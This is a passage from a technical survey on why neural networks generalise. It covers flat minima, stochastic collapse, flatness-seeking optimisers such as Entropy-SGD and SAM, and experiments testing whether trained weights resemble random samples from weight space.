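MacDonald and Vidal (2026), in *Dynamics of Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Near a Manifold of Flat Minima*, prove a general version for squared error with any number of examples. Near the flattest minima, gradient descent with a large step lowers the sharpness (the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian) along the zero-loss set, at a rate proportional to the squared size of the oscillation. The outcome depends on the sharpness λ* of the flattest minima:

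- If η is below 2/λ*, the weights converge to a minimum that is generally not quite the flattest.
- If η equals 2/λ*, they converge to one of the flattest minima, but slowly.
- If η is slightly above 2/λ*, they end up jumping back and forth between two points on either side of a flattest minimum.

In the two-weight model, λ* is 2, so the boundary is at η = 1. The theorem covers only weights that start near the flattest minima. Among other conditions, it requires the largest eigenvalue to be distinct from the others. MacDonald and Vidal show that products of matrices satisfy the theorem's conditions if the target matrix has full rank and a distinct largest singular value.

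In deep networks, the sharpness often rises during training until it reaches about 2/η, where η is the step size, and then hovers there while the loss falls unevenly. This pattern is known as the edge of stability. Large steps thus limit the sharpness, but they don't necessarily lead to the flattest minimum.

### Attraction to simpler networks

Noise that varies across weight space can also hold the weights at points that are not minima. If a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are all zero, and its activation function is zero at zero, the gradient on those weights is zero for every example, so SGD never changes them. Similarly, two neurons with identical weights stay identical. In *Stochastic Collapse*, Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) call such sets of weights invariant and ask when SGD moves towards them.

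Near an invariant set, the noise is proportional to the distance from it. Suppose a random factor of 1.5 or 0.5, with equal chances, multiplies a distance at every step. The average stays the same, but one of each factor multiplies the distance by 0.75, so a typical path shrinks to zero. For a single weight θ with the invariant point at zero, their equation is

dθ = μθ dt + ζθ dB,

where μ is the rate at which the loss pushes the weight away and ζ is the strength of the noise. The logarithm of θ drifts at the rate μ − ζ²/2, so the weight collapses to zero if ζ² > 2μ.

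Stochastic gradient descent can collapse a weight to zero even when zero is a local maximum of the loss. Chen and colleagues show this with L = (θ² − μ)²/4, which has minima at ±√μ and a local maximum at zero. With μ = 1 and noise strength ζ = 0.5, the weight's most probable distance from zero is 0.87, slightly less than the minima's distance of 1. At ζ = 1, the most probable distance is zero, and above ζ = 1.41, all the probability is concentrated at θ = 0. Langevin noise cannot cause this collapse, because it is as strong at zero as anywhere else.

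A strong signal in the data prevents the collapse, but a weak one may not. In the two-weight model with label noise of variance s², the neuron dies only if ηs²/2 > 1. At η = 0.1, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 4.5, while the target is 1. In a linear network that learns from noisy examples produced by another network, Chen and colleagues find that a component of the data never enters the solution if its strength is below ηζ²/2, where ζ is the strength of the gradient noise. Leaving out weak components can lower test error if they are mostly noise. The calculation assumes noise with a special structure that lets each component evolve independently.

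Tests for collapse in two image networks, VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, found large clusters of neurons with nearly identical incoming and outgoing weights in many layers. Higher learning rates generally left fewer distinct neurons, as the theory predicts. Smaller batches should have the same effect, because the noise strength depends on the learning rate divided by the batch size, but changing the batch size had complicated effects with no clear trend.

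They also trained at a learning rate of 0.1 for different lengths of time before cutting it to 0.01. Although training loss and test accuracy had levelled off by 10,000 steps, the runs that stayed longer at the high rate had fewer distinct neurons and reached higher test accuracy after the cut. The theory's explanation is that weights that have had longer to approach an invariant set take longer to escape once the noise weakens. The experiment didn't control the number of distinct neurons separately from training time, so it doesn't establish that having fewer distinct neurons caused the improvement.

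## Training methods that reward flat regions on purpose

In ordinary training, any preference for flat minima is a side effect of the noise and the step size. Some methods instead build the preference into the training objective. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed an early version in 1997. Most of the methods below date from 2015 to 2022. Researchers tested them mainly on image classifiers in those years, and later on language models.

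### Local entropy

A point can be scored by how much low-loss volume surrounds it. Baldassi and colleagues introduced such a score, the local entropy, in 2015 for shallow networks with discrete weights. Chaudhari, Choromanska and colleagues (2016), in *Entropy-SGD*, adapted it to deep networks. For weights w it is

F(w) = log ∫ exp(−[L(w′) + (γ/2)|w′ − w|²]/T) dw′.

This is the logarithm of the total Gibbs weight near w. The penalty on distance sets the size of the neighbourhood, since points much farther than √(T/γ) from w contribute little. Despite its name, F depends on the loss as well as on volume. The free energy of the neighbourhood is −T·F, and training lowers this instead of L.

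In one dimension, take a well with lowest loss L₀ and curvature h. The integral is Gaussian, and at the bottom of the well the new loss is

L₀ + (T/2) log(1 + h/γ),

plus a constant that is the same everywhere. Now compare a narrow well with L₀ = 0 and h = 100 to a distant wide one with L₀ = 0.01 and h = 1. The original loss prefers the narrow well. At T = 0.01 and γ = 1, the new loss is 0.023 in the narrow well and 0.013 in the wide one, so the preference reverses. At γ = 100 the neighbourhood is ten times smaller, the values are 0.003 and 0.010, and the narrow well wins again. The switch comes at γ ≈ 14.5.

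The new loss is also smoother. Its curvature in each well is hγ/(h + γ), so at γ = 1 a curvature of 100 becomes 0.99 and a curvature of 1 becomes 0.5. But each well can still have its own minimum, so a run that starts in the narrow well may stay there even though the wide one now has the lower value.

### Entropy-SGD

Differentiating −T·F gives the gradient

γ(w − ⟨w′⟩),

where ⟨w′⟩ is the average of w′ under the Gibbs distribution inside the integral. Descent therefore moves the weights towards the average low-loss point nearby. At a distance of 0.1 from the bottom of the narrow well, the ordinary gradient is 10. With γ = 1 the average nearby point is only 0.001 from the bottom, so the new gradient is 0.099.

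The average is too hard to compute exactly for a network, so Entropy-SGD estimates it with a short run of Langevin dynamics. One update works as follows:

1. Copy the current weights w into an explorer w′ and a running average μ.
2. Move the explorer by −η′[∇L_B(w′) + γ(w′ − w)] plus a little Gaussian noise, where L_B is the loss on a fresh minibatch.
3. Replace μ by 0.25μ + 0.75w′, so that later positions count most.
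4. After 5 to 20 rounds of steps 2 and 3, move the weights by −ηγ(w − μ).

In most of the experiments, γ starts small and grows during training, so early updates favour wide regions and later ones reduce a function close to the original loss.

With 20 rounds, each update costs 20 gradients instead of one. Chaudhari and colleagues therefore compared methods by their total number of passes over the data. On CIFAR-10, Entropy-SGD had an error of 7.81% after 160 passes and SGD 7.71% after 180, a difference within the spread between runs. The gains came in recurrent networks. A word-prediction network with 66 million weights reached a test perplexity of 77.7 after 25 passes, against 78.6 after 55 passes of SGD. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words among which the model is undecided, so lower is better.)

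The theory behind these results is weaker than the algorithm's name suggests. The argument that Entropy-SGD generalises better than SGD assumes that the Hessian has no eigenvalues near zero. Chaudhari and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic, and in one of the paper's networks about 94% of the eigenvalues were near zero. Their objective sets T = 1, but the noise they add to the explorer is tiny, corresponding to T between 5 × 10⁻⁹ and 5 × 10⁻⁷. At those temperatures, the wide well in the example would be favoured only if it were less than about 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶ higher than the narrow one. Minibatch noise raises the effective temperature by an unknown amount.

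### Local entropy as a differential equation

Chaudhari, Oberman and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Relaxation*, showed that the same smoothing solves a known equation. Let t = 1/γ, and let u(w, t) be the new loss with its constant chosen so that u(w, 0) = L(w). Then

∂u/∂t = −½|∇u|² + (T/2)Δu,

where Δu is the sum of the second derivatives. This is a viscous Hamilton–Jacobi equation. The first term lowers the loss on slopes, which widens valleys. The second raises the loss at the bottom of a valley in proportion to the curvature there. In the quadratic well the curvature at time t is h/(1 + ht), and adding up (T/2)h/(1 + ht) from time zero gives (T/2) log(1 + ht), the penalty found above. Raising γ during training amounts to running t back to zero.

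At T = 0 the second term disappears, and u(w, t) becomes the lowest value of L(w′) + |w′ − w|²/(2t) over all w′. Valleys still widen, but the minima that survive keep their original depth, so the difference in depth between a wide, shallow well and a narrow, deep one stays the same.

One test of whether the entropy matters is a version of the algorithm in *Deep Relaxation* that adds no noise, takes five inner steps, and uses the explorer's last position instead of the average. On CIFAR-10 its error was 7.89% after 145 passes, against 7.96% after 160 for Entropy-SGD and 7.94% after 195 for SGD. So the added noise was unnecessary, although minibatch noise was still present. A third version, which averaged the gradient over random displacements of the weights, did worse, at 9.04%.

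The algorithm follows the gradient of −T·F exactly only if the explorer moves infinitely faster than the weights. *Deep Relaxation of Controlled Stochastic Gradient Descent via Singular Perturbations* (Bardi and Kouhkouh, 2024) justifies this limit more rigorously. Its proof requires γ to be large enough that the explorer's loss, including the distance penalty, is convex, so the explorer has no barriers to cross. Practical runs use 5 to 20 inner steps, which is far from the limit.

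### Coupled copies

Several copies of the network can do the explorer's work in parallel. Suppose w has a probability proportional to exp(yF(w)) for a whole number y. The factor exp(yF) is the y-th power of an integral, which equals a single integral over y copies w₁, …, w_y, each with a penalty on its distance from w. Integrating over w leaves a Gibbs distribution for the copies alone, with the loss

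Σₐ L(wₐ) + (γ/2) Σₐ |wₐ − w̄|²,

where w̄ is their average. Replicated SGD lowers this sum. Each copy trains on its own minibatches, and every few steps the algorithm pulls all the copies towards their average. They can stay apart and all have a low loss only where the low-loss region is wide. As γ grows, they collapse to a single point.

Entropy-SGD closely resembles elastic averaging SGD, which Zhang, Choromanska and LeCun designed for parallel training without considering entropy. *Deep Relaxation* derives elastic averaging SGD from local entropy by replacing part of the average over time with an average over copies of the network. *Parle* (2017) combines the two methods by running Entropy-SGD within each copy, so the copies rarely need to communicate.

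In *Entropic gradient descent algorithms and wide flat minima*, Pittorino, Lucibello and colleagues (2020) compared these methods with SGD on image classifiers, using three copies for replicated SGD and five inner steps for Entropy-SGD. The first three columns below give the test error in per cent after the same total number of passes. In the last column, each copy made as many passes as SGD did.

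| Network and images | SGD | Entropy-SGD | Replicated SGD | Replicated SGD, three times the passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 13.1 | 12.1 | 12.4 | 11.8 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 6.4 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.3 |
| PyramidNet, CIFAR-10 | 2.1 | not tested | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| EfficientNet-B0, CIFAR-100 | 20.5 | 20.1 | 20.6 | 19.5 |
| ResNet-50, Tiny ImageNet | 45.2 | 41.7 | 41.5 | 39.2 |

With the same amount of computation, the gains are large only where SGD did poorly. The last column has no matching SGD run with three times the passes, so we can't separate the effect of the coupling from that of the extra computation.

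Pittorino and colleagues also added random noise to the trained weights of a ResNet-18. The training error rose less for the two entropic methods than for SGD, so the entropic methods had reached flatter regions.

Both methods treat all layers the same way, although gradient noise differs from layer to layer. Musso (2020), in *Partial local entropy and anisotropy in deep weight spaces*, smoothed the loss over only a subset of the weights and reported that this gave better image classification than smoothing over all of them.

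### Noise in one layer at a time

Adding random noise of variance σ² to every weight before computing each gradient rewards flatness with less computation, since it still takes only one gradient per step. The noise penalises the trace of the Hessian, as in the two-weight model. Orvieto, Kersting and colleagues (2023), in *Explicit Regularization in Overparametrized Models via Noise Injection*, found that this method fails in wide networks.

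Consider a linear network f(x) = Σ uᵢvᵢx with d hidden units. If uᵢ receives noise ξᵢ and vᵢ receives noise ξ′ᵢ, the output for x = 1 changes by

Σ (uᵢξ′ᵢ + vᵢξᵢ) + Σ ξᵢξ′ᵢ.

Suppose the squares of the uᵢ add up to 1, and so do those of the vᵢ. The first sum then has variance 2σ² at any width, but the second has variance dσ⁴. At σ = 0.1, the first variance is 0.02, while the second is 0.01 for 100 units and 1 for 10,000. In this linear network, the second sum raises the average loss by the same amount for all weights, so it carries no information about flatness and only makes each individual gradient much noisier.

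The remedy is to perturb one randomly chosen layer at each step, which avoids products of two noise terms. With M layers, noise of variance Mσ² in the chosen layer gives the same average penalty as before. In a two-layer linear network, this penalty favours solutions whose matrix of training outputs has a small sum of singular values. It therefore changes which function the network learns, much as weight decay does.

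Orvieto and colleagues tested both kinds of noise on a ResNet-18 with about 11 million weights, trained on CIFAR-10. Noise in one layer at a time raised test accuracy by about 0.3 percentage points from a baseline of 94.4%, averaged over three runs. Noise in all layers at once helped only when it was very small and reduced accuracy for σ above 0.1.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), from Foret and colleagues, replaces the average over nearby points with the worst case. It lowers

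max L(w + δ) over all displacements δ with |δ| ≤ ρ.

Each SAM step approximates the worst displacement by moving a distance ρ uphill along the gradient, then computes a second gradient there and applies it to the original weights. In the two-weight model at (4, 0.26), just off the hyperbola, the ordinary gradient is about (0.01, 0.16). With ρ = 0.1, SAM first moves to (4.01, 0.36), where the gradient is (0.16, 1.77). This second gradient stays large near the valley floor, so the weights keep bouncing across the valley and drift to where it curves less. Because each step computes two gradients, SAM takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training.

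At the floor of a valley with curvatures hᵢ, each method adds a different penalty to the loss. The last two columns compare a valley with curvatures (4, 0, 0) to one with curvatures (1, 1, 1).

| Method | Penalty | (4, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local entropy, γ = 1 | (T/2) Σ log(1 + hᵢ/γ) | 0.80T | 1.04T |
| Random weight noise | (σ²/2) Σ hᵢ | 2σ² | 1.5σ² |
| SAM, exact worst case | (ρ²/2) max hᵢ | 2ρ² | 0.5ρ² |

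Local entropy favours the first valley and the other two methods favour the second, so "flat" means different things in different methods. The distinction is less clear with minibatches, because SAM with very small batches approximately penalises the trace of the Hessian instead of its largest eigenvalue.

### Trials on language models

SAM did well in early tests on pretrained language models. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Improves Language Model Generalization* (2021) reports that SAM improved results at every model size when public models were fine-tuned for 250,000 steps. An approximation cut SAM's running time from about 2 times to 1.2 times that of ordinary training.

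*Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM* (2025) concludes that plain SAM is ineffective for language modelling because it lowers sharpness mainly by manipulating the logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. For a two-way choice, the curvature of the loss with respect to the logit is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. This curvature falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so sharpness can drop as predictions become more confident, even if the network doesn't learn a simpler function. Two modifications, one of which targets the sharpness of the function itself, restored SAM's benefits at several model sizes.

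Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether flatter models also forget less of what they learned in pretraining. Fine-tuning moves the weights, which raises the original loss less in a flat region. The team pretrained models of 20 to 150 million weights on up to 192 billion tokens (pieces of text) with either SAM or AdamW, a standard optimiser. The SAM models had a similar or worse pretraining loss. But when the team fine-tuned 60-million-weight models on computer code to the same level, the pretraining loss rose by 0.1 for SAM and 0.5 for AdamW. The advantage persisted between models with equal pretraining loss, so slower training with SAM does not explain it.

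Another experiment limited the extra computation by taking a one-billion-weight model already trained on 4 trillion tokens and training it on 50 billion more with each optimiser. SAM reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics and by 40% after compressing the weights to 4 bits. SAM doubles the computation in this phase, which adds only about 1% to the computation of the original training.

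With AdamW, higher peak learning rates and a shorter final period of decreasing rates also reduced forgetting, as SAM did, even when they raised the pretraining loss. They required no extra computation per step.

### What the gains imply for ordinary training

In Pittorino and colleagues' experiments, SGD stopped in sharper regions than the entropic methods. Those methods' gains in test accuracy suggest that flatter solutions can be better than the ones SGD finds, but they do not show that flatness is why SGD's solutions predict well.

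Entropy-SGD's gains may not come from flatness. On CIFAR-10, it reached a slightly lower training loss than SGD, 0.0336 against 0.0353, so it may be a better optimiser. On MNIST, Chaudhari and colleagues also used less dropout with Entropy-SGD than with the baseline. The inner loop averages many gradients, which could help without a reward for volume. Entropy-SGD also performed just as well without noise.

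In the language-model experiments, flatter models were more robust to later changes to their weights, which follows almost directly from the definition of flatness. However, they did not predict new text better before those changes. The image experiments tend to mix these two benefits.

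## Evidence from volume: does training behave like random sampling?

Methods that seek flat regions change how training works, so we learn little from them about why networks trained with ordinary SGD predict well. A more direct test is to remove the optimiser and compare trained weights with weights drawn at random, where both fit the training set. If the volume hypothesis is right and good solutions fill more of weight space than bad ones, the random weights should predict about as well as the trained ones.

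### Guess and check

The procedure for this test, known as guess and check, is simple:

1. Draw all the weights from a fixed distribution, usually similar to the one that supplies the starting weights for training.
2. Keep the network if it classifies every training example correctly. Otherwise draw again.
3. Compare the test error of the networks kept with that of networks that SGD trained on the same examples.

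The surviving networks are exact samples from a Bayesian posterior whose likelihood is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for anything else. Each function appears in proportion to the volume of weights that compute it. Volume can favour useless functions, as in neural heat death, but step 2 discards dead networks because they don't fit the data.

If every way of labelling the images had the same volume, fitting the training images would not help predict the labels of new ones, and guess and check would be right half the time on a two-class task. Any accuracy above 50% with guess and check therefore comes from the architecture and the distribution in step 1, and any further gain under SGD comes from the optimiser.

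Random sampling becomes impractical as the number of training images grows. If random networks labelled images like coin flips, fitting 16 two-class images would take about 65,000 draws and fitting 32 would take about 4 billion. Direct experiments therefore use at most around 32 images.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, distinguish stronger and weaker forms of the hypothesis. In the strongest form, training draws its weights from the Bayesian posterior. They think this is false for real networks, because gradient descent doesn't spread the weights within a valley as the posterior does. For example, suppose the starting weights have a standard deviation of 1 and the loss has curvatures 1 and 0.01 in two directions. After 10 units of gradient flow, the spreads are 0.000045 and 0.90, a ratio of about 20,000, whereas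 the Gibbs distribution has a ratio of 10 at every temperature. The weaker form, which they find more realistic, is only that training ends in each valley about as often as its volume would suggest.

### SGD against the Bayesian posterior

The idea that SGD resembles posterior sampling is older than guess and check. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) argues in its appendix that a posterior sample lands near a minimum with probability proportional to the minimum's evidence, which is larger for deeper and wider minima. SGD would do the same if its minibatch noise were like Langevin noise, but it isn't, so the resemblance has to be measured.

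Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) made the most detailed comparison in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell odd from even digits, using 10,000 MNIST images. They did this a million times from fresh random weights, stopping each run after the first pass with no training errors. To compare functions, they recorded the labels that each network gave to 100 test images, which have 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible labellings. They estimated the posterior with a million samples from a Gaussian process, which describes the functions that random networks compute in the limit of infinite width.

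SGD had an average test error of 1.88%, and the posterior had 1.61%. The two samples shared 913 functions, which accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior samples. A few tens of functions made up 90% of each sample, and the probabilities that SGD and the posterior gave a function usually agreed to within a factor of ten. Only about one labelling in 10²⁵ has three errors or fewer, so the posterior is very strongly weighted towards accurate functions. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing and for a recurrent network on film reviews. The match was looser with cross-entropy loss, possibly because computing the posterior then required a further approximation.

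Mingard and colleagues also found that each test image has its own chance of being misclassified, and that these chances are nearly independent across images. The comparison between SGD and the posterior therefore comes down to about 100 numbers, one per image. Their agreement means that largely the same images are hard to classify under both, which is a much weaker finding than agreement over 10³⁰ unrelated functions.

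Methods with similar test errors can still produce different functions. The neural tangent kernel, which approximates gradient descent with tiny steps on an infinitely wide network, had an average error of 1.69%, between the other two. But the functions it produced accounted for only 65.8% of the SGD runs. Guess-and-check studies that compare only average accuracy could miss this kind of difference.

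The largest gap in the evidence concerns finite networks, because a Gaussian process leaves out whatever a network of ordinary width does differently. Mingard and colleagues mention that in 2020 Wenzel and colleagues found larger differences between SGD and the posterior when they used Monte Carlo sampling to approximate the posterior of finite-width networks. The close match is well supported for very wide networks on easy two-class tasks, but in doubt elsewhere.

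### A match that depended on the starting weights

In 2023, *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, by Chiang, Ni and colleagues, extended guess and check to finite networks and proposed the volume hypothesis under that name. The experiments used LeNet, a small convolutional network, with more than 10,000 weights. They fit it to 2 to 32 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 and tested it on 10,000. The network was large enough that it could have fit the training images while getting every test image wrong. Guess and check, with weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, still predicted about as well as SGD, and wider networks did better.

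This match held only when the team rescaled each layer to a standard size and compared networks with similar training loss. Chiang warns in slides on the work that SGD would otherwise do much better, since most random networks that fit the data have a higher loss. On larger training sets, the team tried other methods that use no gradients, such as changing one weight at a time, and found that they generalised about as well as SGD. These methods don't test the volume hypothesis directly, as Chiang acknowledges, because they search locally instead of drawing networks at random.

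Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the match between SGD and guess and check to poor starting weights for SGD. Multiplying all the weights in one layer of a ReLU network by a positive number scales the outputs without changing the classification, so guess and check gives the same results whether it draws weights between −1 and 1 or from a smaller range. The range does affect SGD, because large starting weights produce large outputs, which make the loss tiny once every training example is on the correct side of the decision boundary. The gradients then nearly vanish, and training stalls with some examples still close to the boundary.

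They repeated the comparison with 16 images of the digits 0 and 7 and 2,000 networks per method. With starting weights between −1 and 1, SGD averaged 83.6% test accuracy, against 82.8% for guess and check. With the standard, smaller starting weights, SGD reached 96.3% and guess and check did not improve.

Comparing networks at equal loss doesn't solve the problem, because the answer depends on how one normalises the loss. Chiang and colleagues divided the network's output by the product of the sizes of its layers. At a fixed value of this normalised loss, guess and check improves with width. Peleg and Hein divided by an estimate of how fast the output can change with the input, and with that normalisation guess and check gets worse with width. They based their main conclusions on test accuracy, which requires no normalisation.

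Peleg and Hein also started SGD from random networks that already fit the data. Further training almost always raised test accuracy. So for these tiny training sets, the functions that SGD finds take up only a small part of the volume of parameter space that fits the data.

### Width and depth

Peleg and Hein next varied the size of the networks. They attributed an effect of size to the architecture if it appeared with both SGD and guess and check, and to the optimiser if it appeared only with SGD. For each size, they collected 100 networks per method that fit the training data, and they repeated this on four random subsets of the data. The training sets had at most 32 images for MNIST and 24 for CIFAR-10, and the networks were versions of LeNet, a fully connected network and a small ResNet.

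SGD did better with wider networks in every case, but guess and check kept about the same test accuracy and chance of fitting the data. Deeper random networks were less likely to fit the data and predicted less accurately when they did, while SGD stayed level or got worse with depth. The benefit of width therefore seems to come from SGD, and the harm from depth mostly from the architecture. Deep networks do well with enough data, but Peleg and Hein could not run guess and check at that scale, so they do not claim that depth is harmful in general.

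Even the narrowest network could generalise well when SGD trained it on 400 images. So weights that generalise well existed for that network, but SGD did not find them with a few dozen images.

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied the same question in a model simple enough for proofs. The model is a product of weight matrices that has to recover an unknown low-rank matrix from a limited number of measurements, each a weighted sum of the matrix's entries. In the special case of matrix completion, each measurement reveals one entry. The model can include an activation function between the layers.

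They prove that as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, guess and check does no better than chance, meaning drawing one set of weights and ignoring the data. This happens because each entry of the product is a sum over the hidden units, and with enough units the entries behave like independent Gaussian variables. In the 2 × 2 example with both diagonal entries equal to 1, the diagonal then gives no information about the other two entries. For Gaussian weights, the advantage over chance shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k, where k is the width. But gradient descent from small starting weights provably recovers the matrix in a two-layer linear network with suitable measurements. This was the first proof of a case in which gradient descent does better than guess and check.

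The theorem requires an antisymmetric activation function, which excludes ReLU. It also fixes how closely the network must fit the data before letting the width grow, so guess and check might still work if the tolerance shrank with width.

Depth helps guess and check in this model. A product of many random matrices stretches one direction far more than the others. For 2 × 2 Gaussian matrices, the ratio of the singular values roughly doubles with each layer in the long run, so a ten-layer product typically has a ratio of a thousand or more and is almost rank one. If the target is also rank one, nearly all the random networks that fit the measurements are close to it. For linear networks with a rank-one target and a prior that rescales the product to unit size, Alexander and colleagues prove that the probability of a poor solution falls at least as fast as 1/d, where d is the depth. In their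 experiments with 5 × 5 matrices and 15 measurements, guess and check improved with depth up to ten layers, the most they tried.

This result seems to contradict Peleg and Hein, who found that depth hurts, but the tasks differ. Alexander and colleagues chose a rank-one target, and depth makes near-rank-one matrices plentiful. Depth would not help if the target had several equal singular values. The theorem does not cover image classifiers with ReLU units, which have other biases.

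*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves a more favourable result for ReLU networks of any depth, with weights drawn uniformly from a bounded range, conditional on fitting the data. If a small network of width w and depth d computes the target function, a large network of width W and depth D can contain a copy of it. Controlling the weights into the copy's w units, about wW per layer, is enough to keep the other units from interfering. The remaining weights are almost free, so the weight settings that contain a copy fill a large volume. With w = 10, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the copy restricts only about 100,000 of some 10 million weights.

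With n examples, the probability of an inaccurate output on a new input is then at most of order

wdWD/n,

leaving out logarithmic factors. The factor d appears because small changes in continuous weights can grow from layer to layer. In the example with d = 3, the bound needs at least 300,000 training examples to say anything, and more once the constants are included. It grows with W, so it is consistent with the failure of very wide networks under guess and check. Madhow and Wang also allow wrong training labels, but if a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the bound is of order Wε. For a network 1,000 units wide, it is useless unless fewer than about one label in 1,000 is wrong.

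### Counting networks by test accuracy

Random sampling rarely finds weights that fit a large training set, so researchers need another way to measure volume. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, used a method from molecular dynamics, the simulation of moving atoms. They estimated how much of weight space has each combination of training loss and test performance. At low training loss, the most common test performance often matched or beat that of carefully tuned SGD. The journal version, *High entropy advantage in neural networks generalizability* (2026), adds that the advantage was larger in narrower networks.

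Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, tried to reconcile this study with Peleg and Hein's. They suspected that the results differed because of training set size, since Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 examples. They therefore measured volume for 30, 300 and 600 images in ten classes, from MNIST and from Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). Their three convolutional networks had about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, so volume was a count of weight settings.

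The count g(A, Q) is the number of settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. Pakman and colleagues estimated it with the Wang–Landau algorithm, which *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* had earlier applied to a small spiral dataset. The algorithm starts with the same guess for every count and takes a random walk through the weights:

1. Flip a few weights, here three to nine, and compute the new accuracies.
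2. Accept the change with probability g(old)/g(new), or always if this ratio is above 1.
3. Multiply the estimate of g at the current accuracies by a factor f, which makes the walk less likely to return there.
4. When the walk has visited all the accuracies about equally often, reduce f to its square root and continue.

As f approaches 1, the estimates settle. The walk spends as much time at rare accuracies as at common ones, so it can count settings that random draws would never hit. But it is slow, and the longest run took 645 hours on several graphics processors.

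A random network that fits the training set would almost certainly have the test accuracy with the highest count. These are the results for the base network, in per cent. GD means full-batch training, and both GD and SGD used the Adam optimiser.

| Images | Training examples | Random | GD | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 |
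| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 69.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 75.7 |

Across the three networks, the advantage of gradient training over random sampling shrank in all twelve comparisons as the number of examples rose from 30 to 300, and in eight of the twelve as it rose from 300 to 600. At 600 examples it was still 5 to 14 percentage points. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate.

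That conclusion depends partly on how one measures the gap. On MNIST, random sampling made about 1.6 to 1.7 times as many test errors as full-batch gradient descent with 30 examples, and 1.9 to 2.2 times as many with 600, so the relative advantage of gradient descent grew. On Fashion-MNIST, the gap shrank by either measure. One would also expect the gap between almost any two methods that fit the data to shrink, because enough examples leave few functions to choose from.

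It is also uncertain whether the size of the training set explains why the earlier studies disagreed. Pakman and colleagues describe Yang and colleagues' training sets as large, but their counts stop at 600 examples, where gradient training was still ahead in every case. The two studies differ in other ways that may matter. Yang and colleagues looked at networks with low training loss, whereas Pakman and colleagues counted every network without training errors, including those that barely classify some examples correctly. Chiang and colleagues had found that, among networks with no training errors, those with lower normalised loss predict better. Pakman and colleagues also acknowledge that weights restricted to +1 and −1 may behave differently from continuous ones.

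Random sampling can even find much better solutions than gradient-based training does. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* studies grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it predicts new data well. The paper also uses Wang–Landau methods, and it reports an especially strong advantage for high-entropy states in this setting. It attributes this advantage to gradient-based training lowering the loss too quickly and trapping the network in poor solutions.

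### The volume around a trained network

None of these methods can sample a large trained network. Scherlis and Belrose instead estimate the volume around one such network. They define its neighbourhood as the weights reachable in a straight line from the trained weights without the predictions changing by more than a set amount, usually a relative entropy of 0.01. The volume of this region, weighted by the Gaussian distribution of the starting weights, is the probability that one random draw from that distribution lands in it. For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million weights, they estimate this probability at one in 10^360,000,000.

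To estimate the volume, they pick a random direction and find the distance r at which the predictions have changed too much. With n weights and no Gaussian weighting, the volume is proportional to the average of rⁿ over all directions. This estimate is correct on average but almost always far too small, because rare directions with very large r dominate the average.

Suppose the neighbourhood is an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions, with a radius of 1 along half of the axes and 10 along the other half. A random direction mixes all the axes, and the short ones limit it to a distance of about 1.4. But the ellipsoid has the volume of a ball with radius √10 ≈ 3.2, which is about 10³⁵² times the volume of a ball with radius 1.4. No feasible number of random directions would close this gap. The chance that an estimate exceeds the true volume by a factor of c is at most 1/c, so a typical estimate serves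 as a lower bound, and a method that gives a larger number is usually more accurate.

Scherlis and Belrose use this fact to improve the estimate by sampling flat directions more often and correcting for the oversampling. They find these directions in large networks using the running averages of squared gradients that the Adam optimiser already stores. This raised the estimates substantially, but nobody knows how far they remain from the true volume.

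During the training of Pythia 31M, the estimated volume dropped quickly at first and then declined smoothly. We would expect this if the network was learning more specific functions, which take more information to describe. The decline also means that training keeps moving to rarer parts of weight space as the loss falls, so volume can matter only when we compare networks with similar loss.

For such a comparison, they trained an image network with 3.4 million weights on CIFAR-10, and a second one with an extra term in the loss that rewarded wrong answers on a separate "poison" set. Both fitted the training data, but the poisoned network predicted worse. By the end of training it also had the smaller volume, even when measured on images outside the poison set. But it had the larger volume for much of training, until around 30,000 steps, when the two networks' losses on the validation and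 poison sets moved sharply apart.

Huang and colleagues found the same difference in small networks in 2020. Poisoning shows that bad solutions exist and that each has less volume around it, which would help explain why ordinary training avoids them. It doesn't show that training picks solutions in proportion to their volume, because the poison term, not chance, led the network to the bad ones. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) raises another difficulty. Many small regions can together have more volume than one large region, so the volume around a single network doesn't determine how much space its kind of solution fills.

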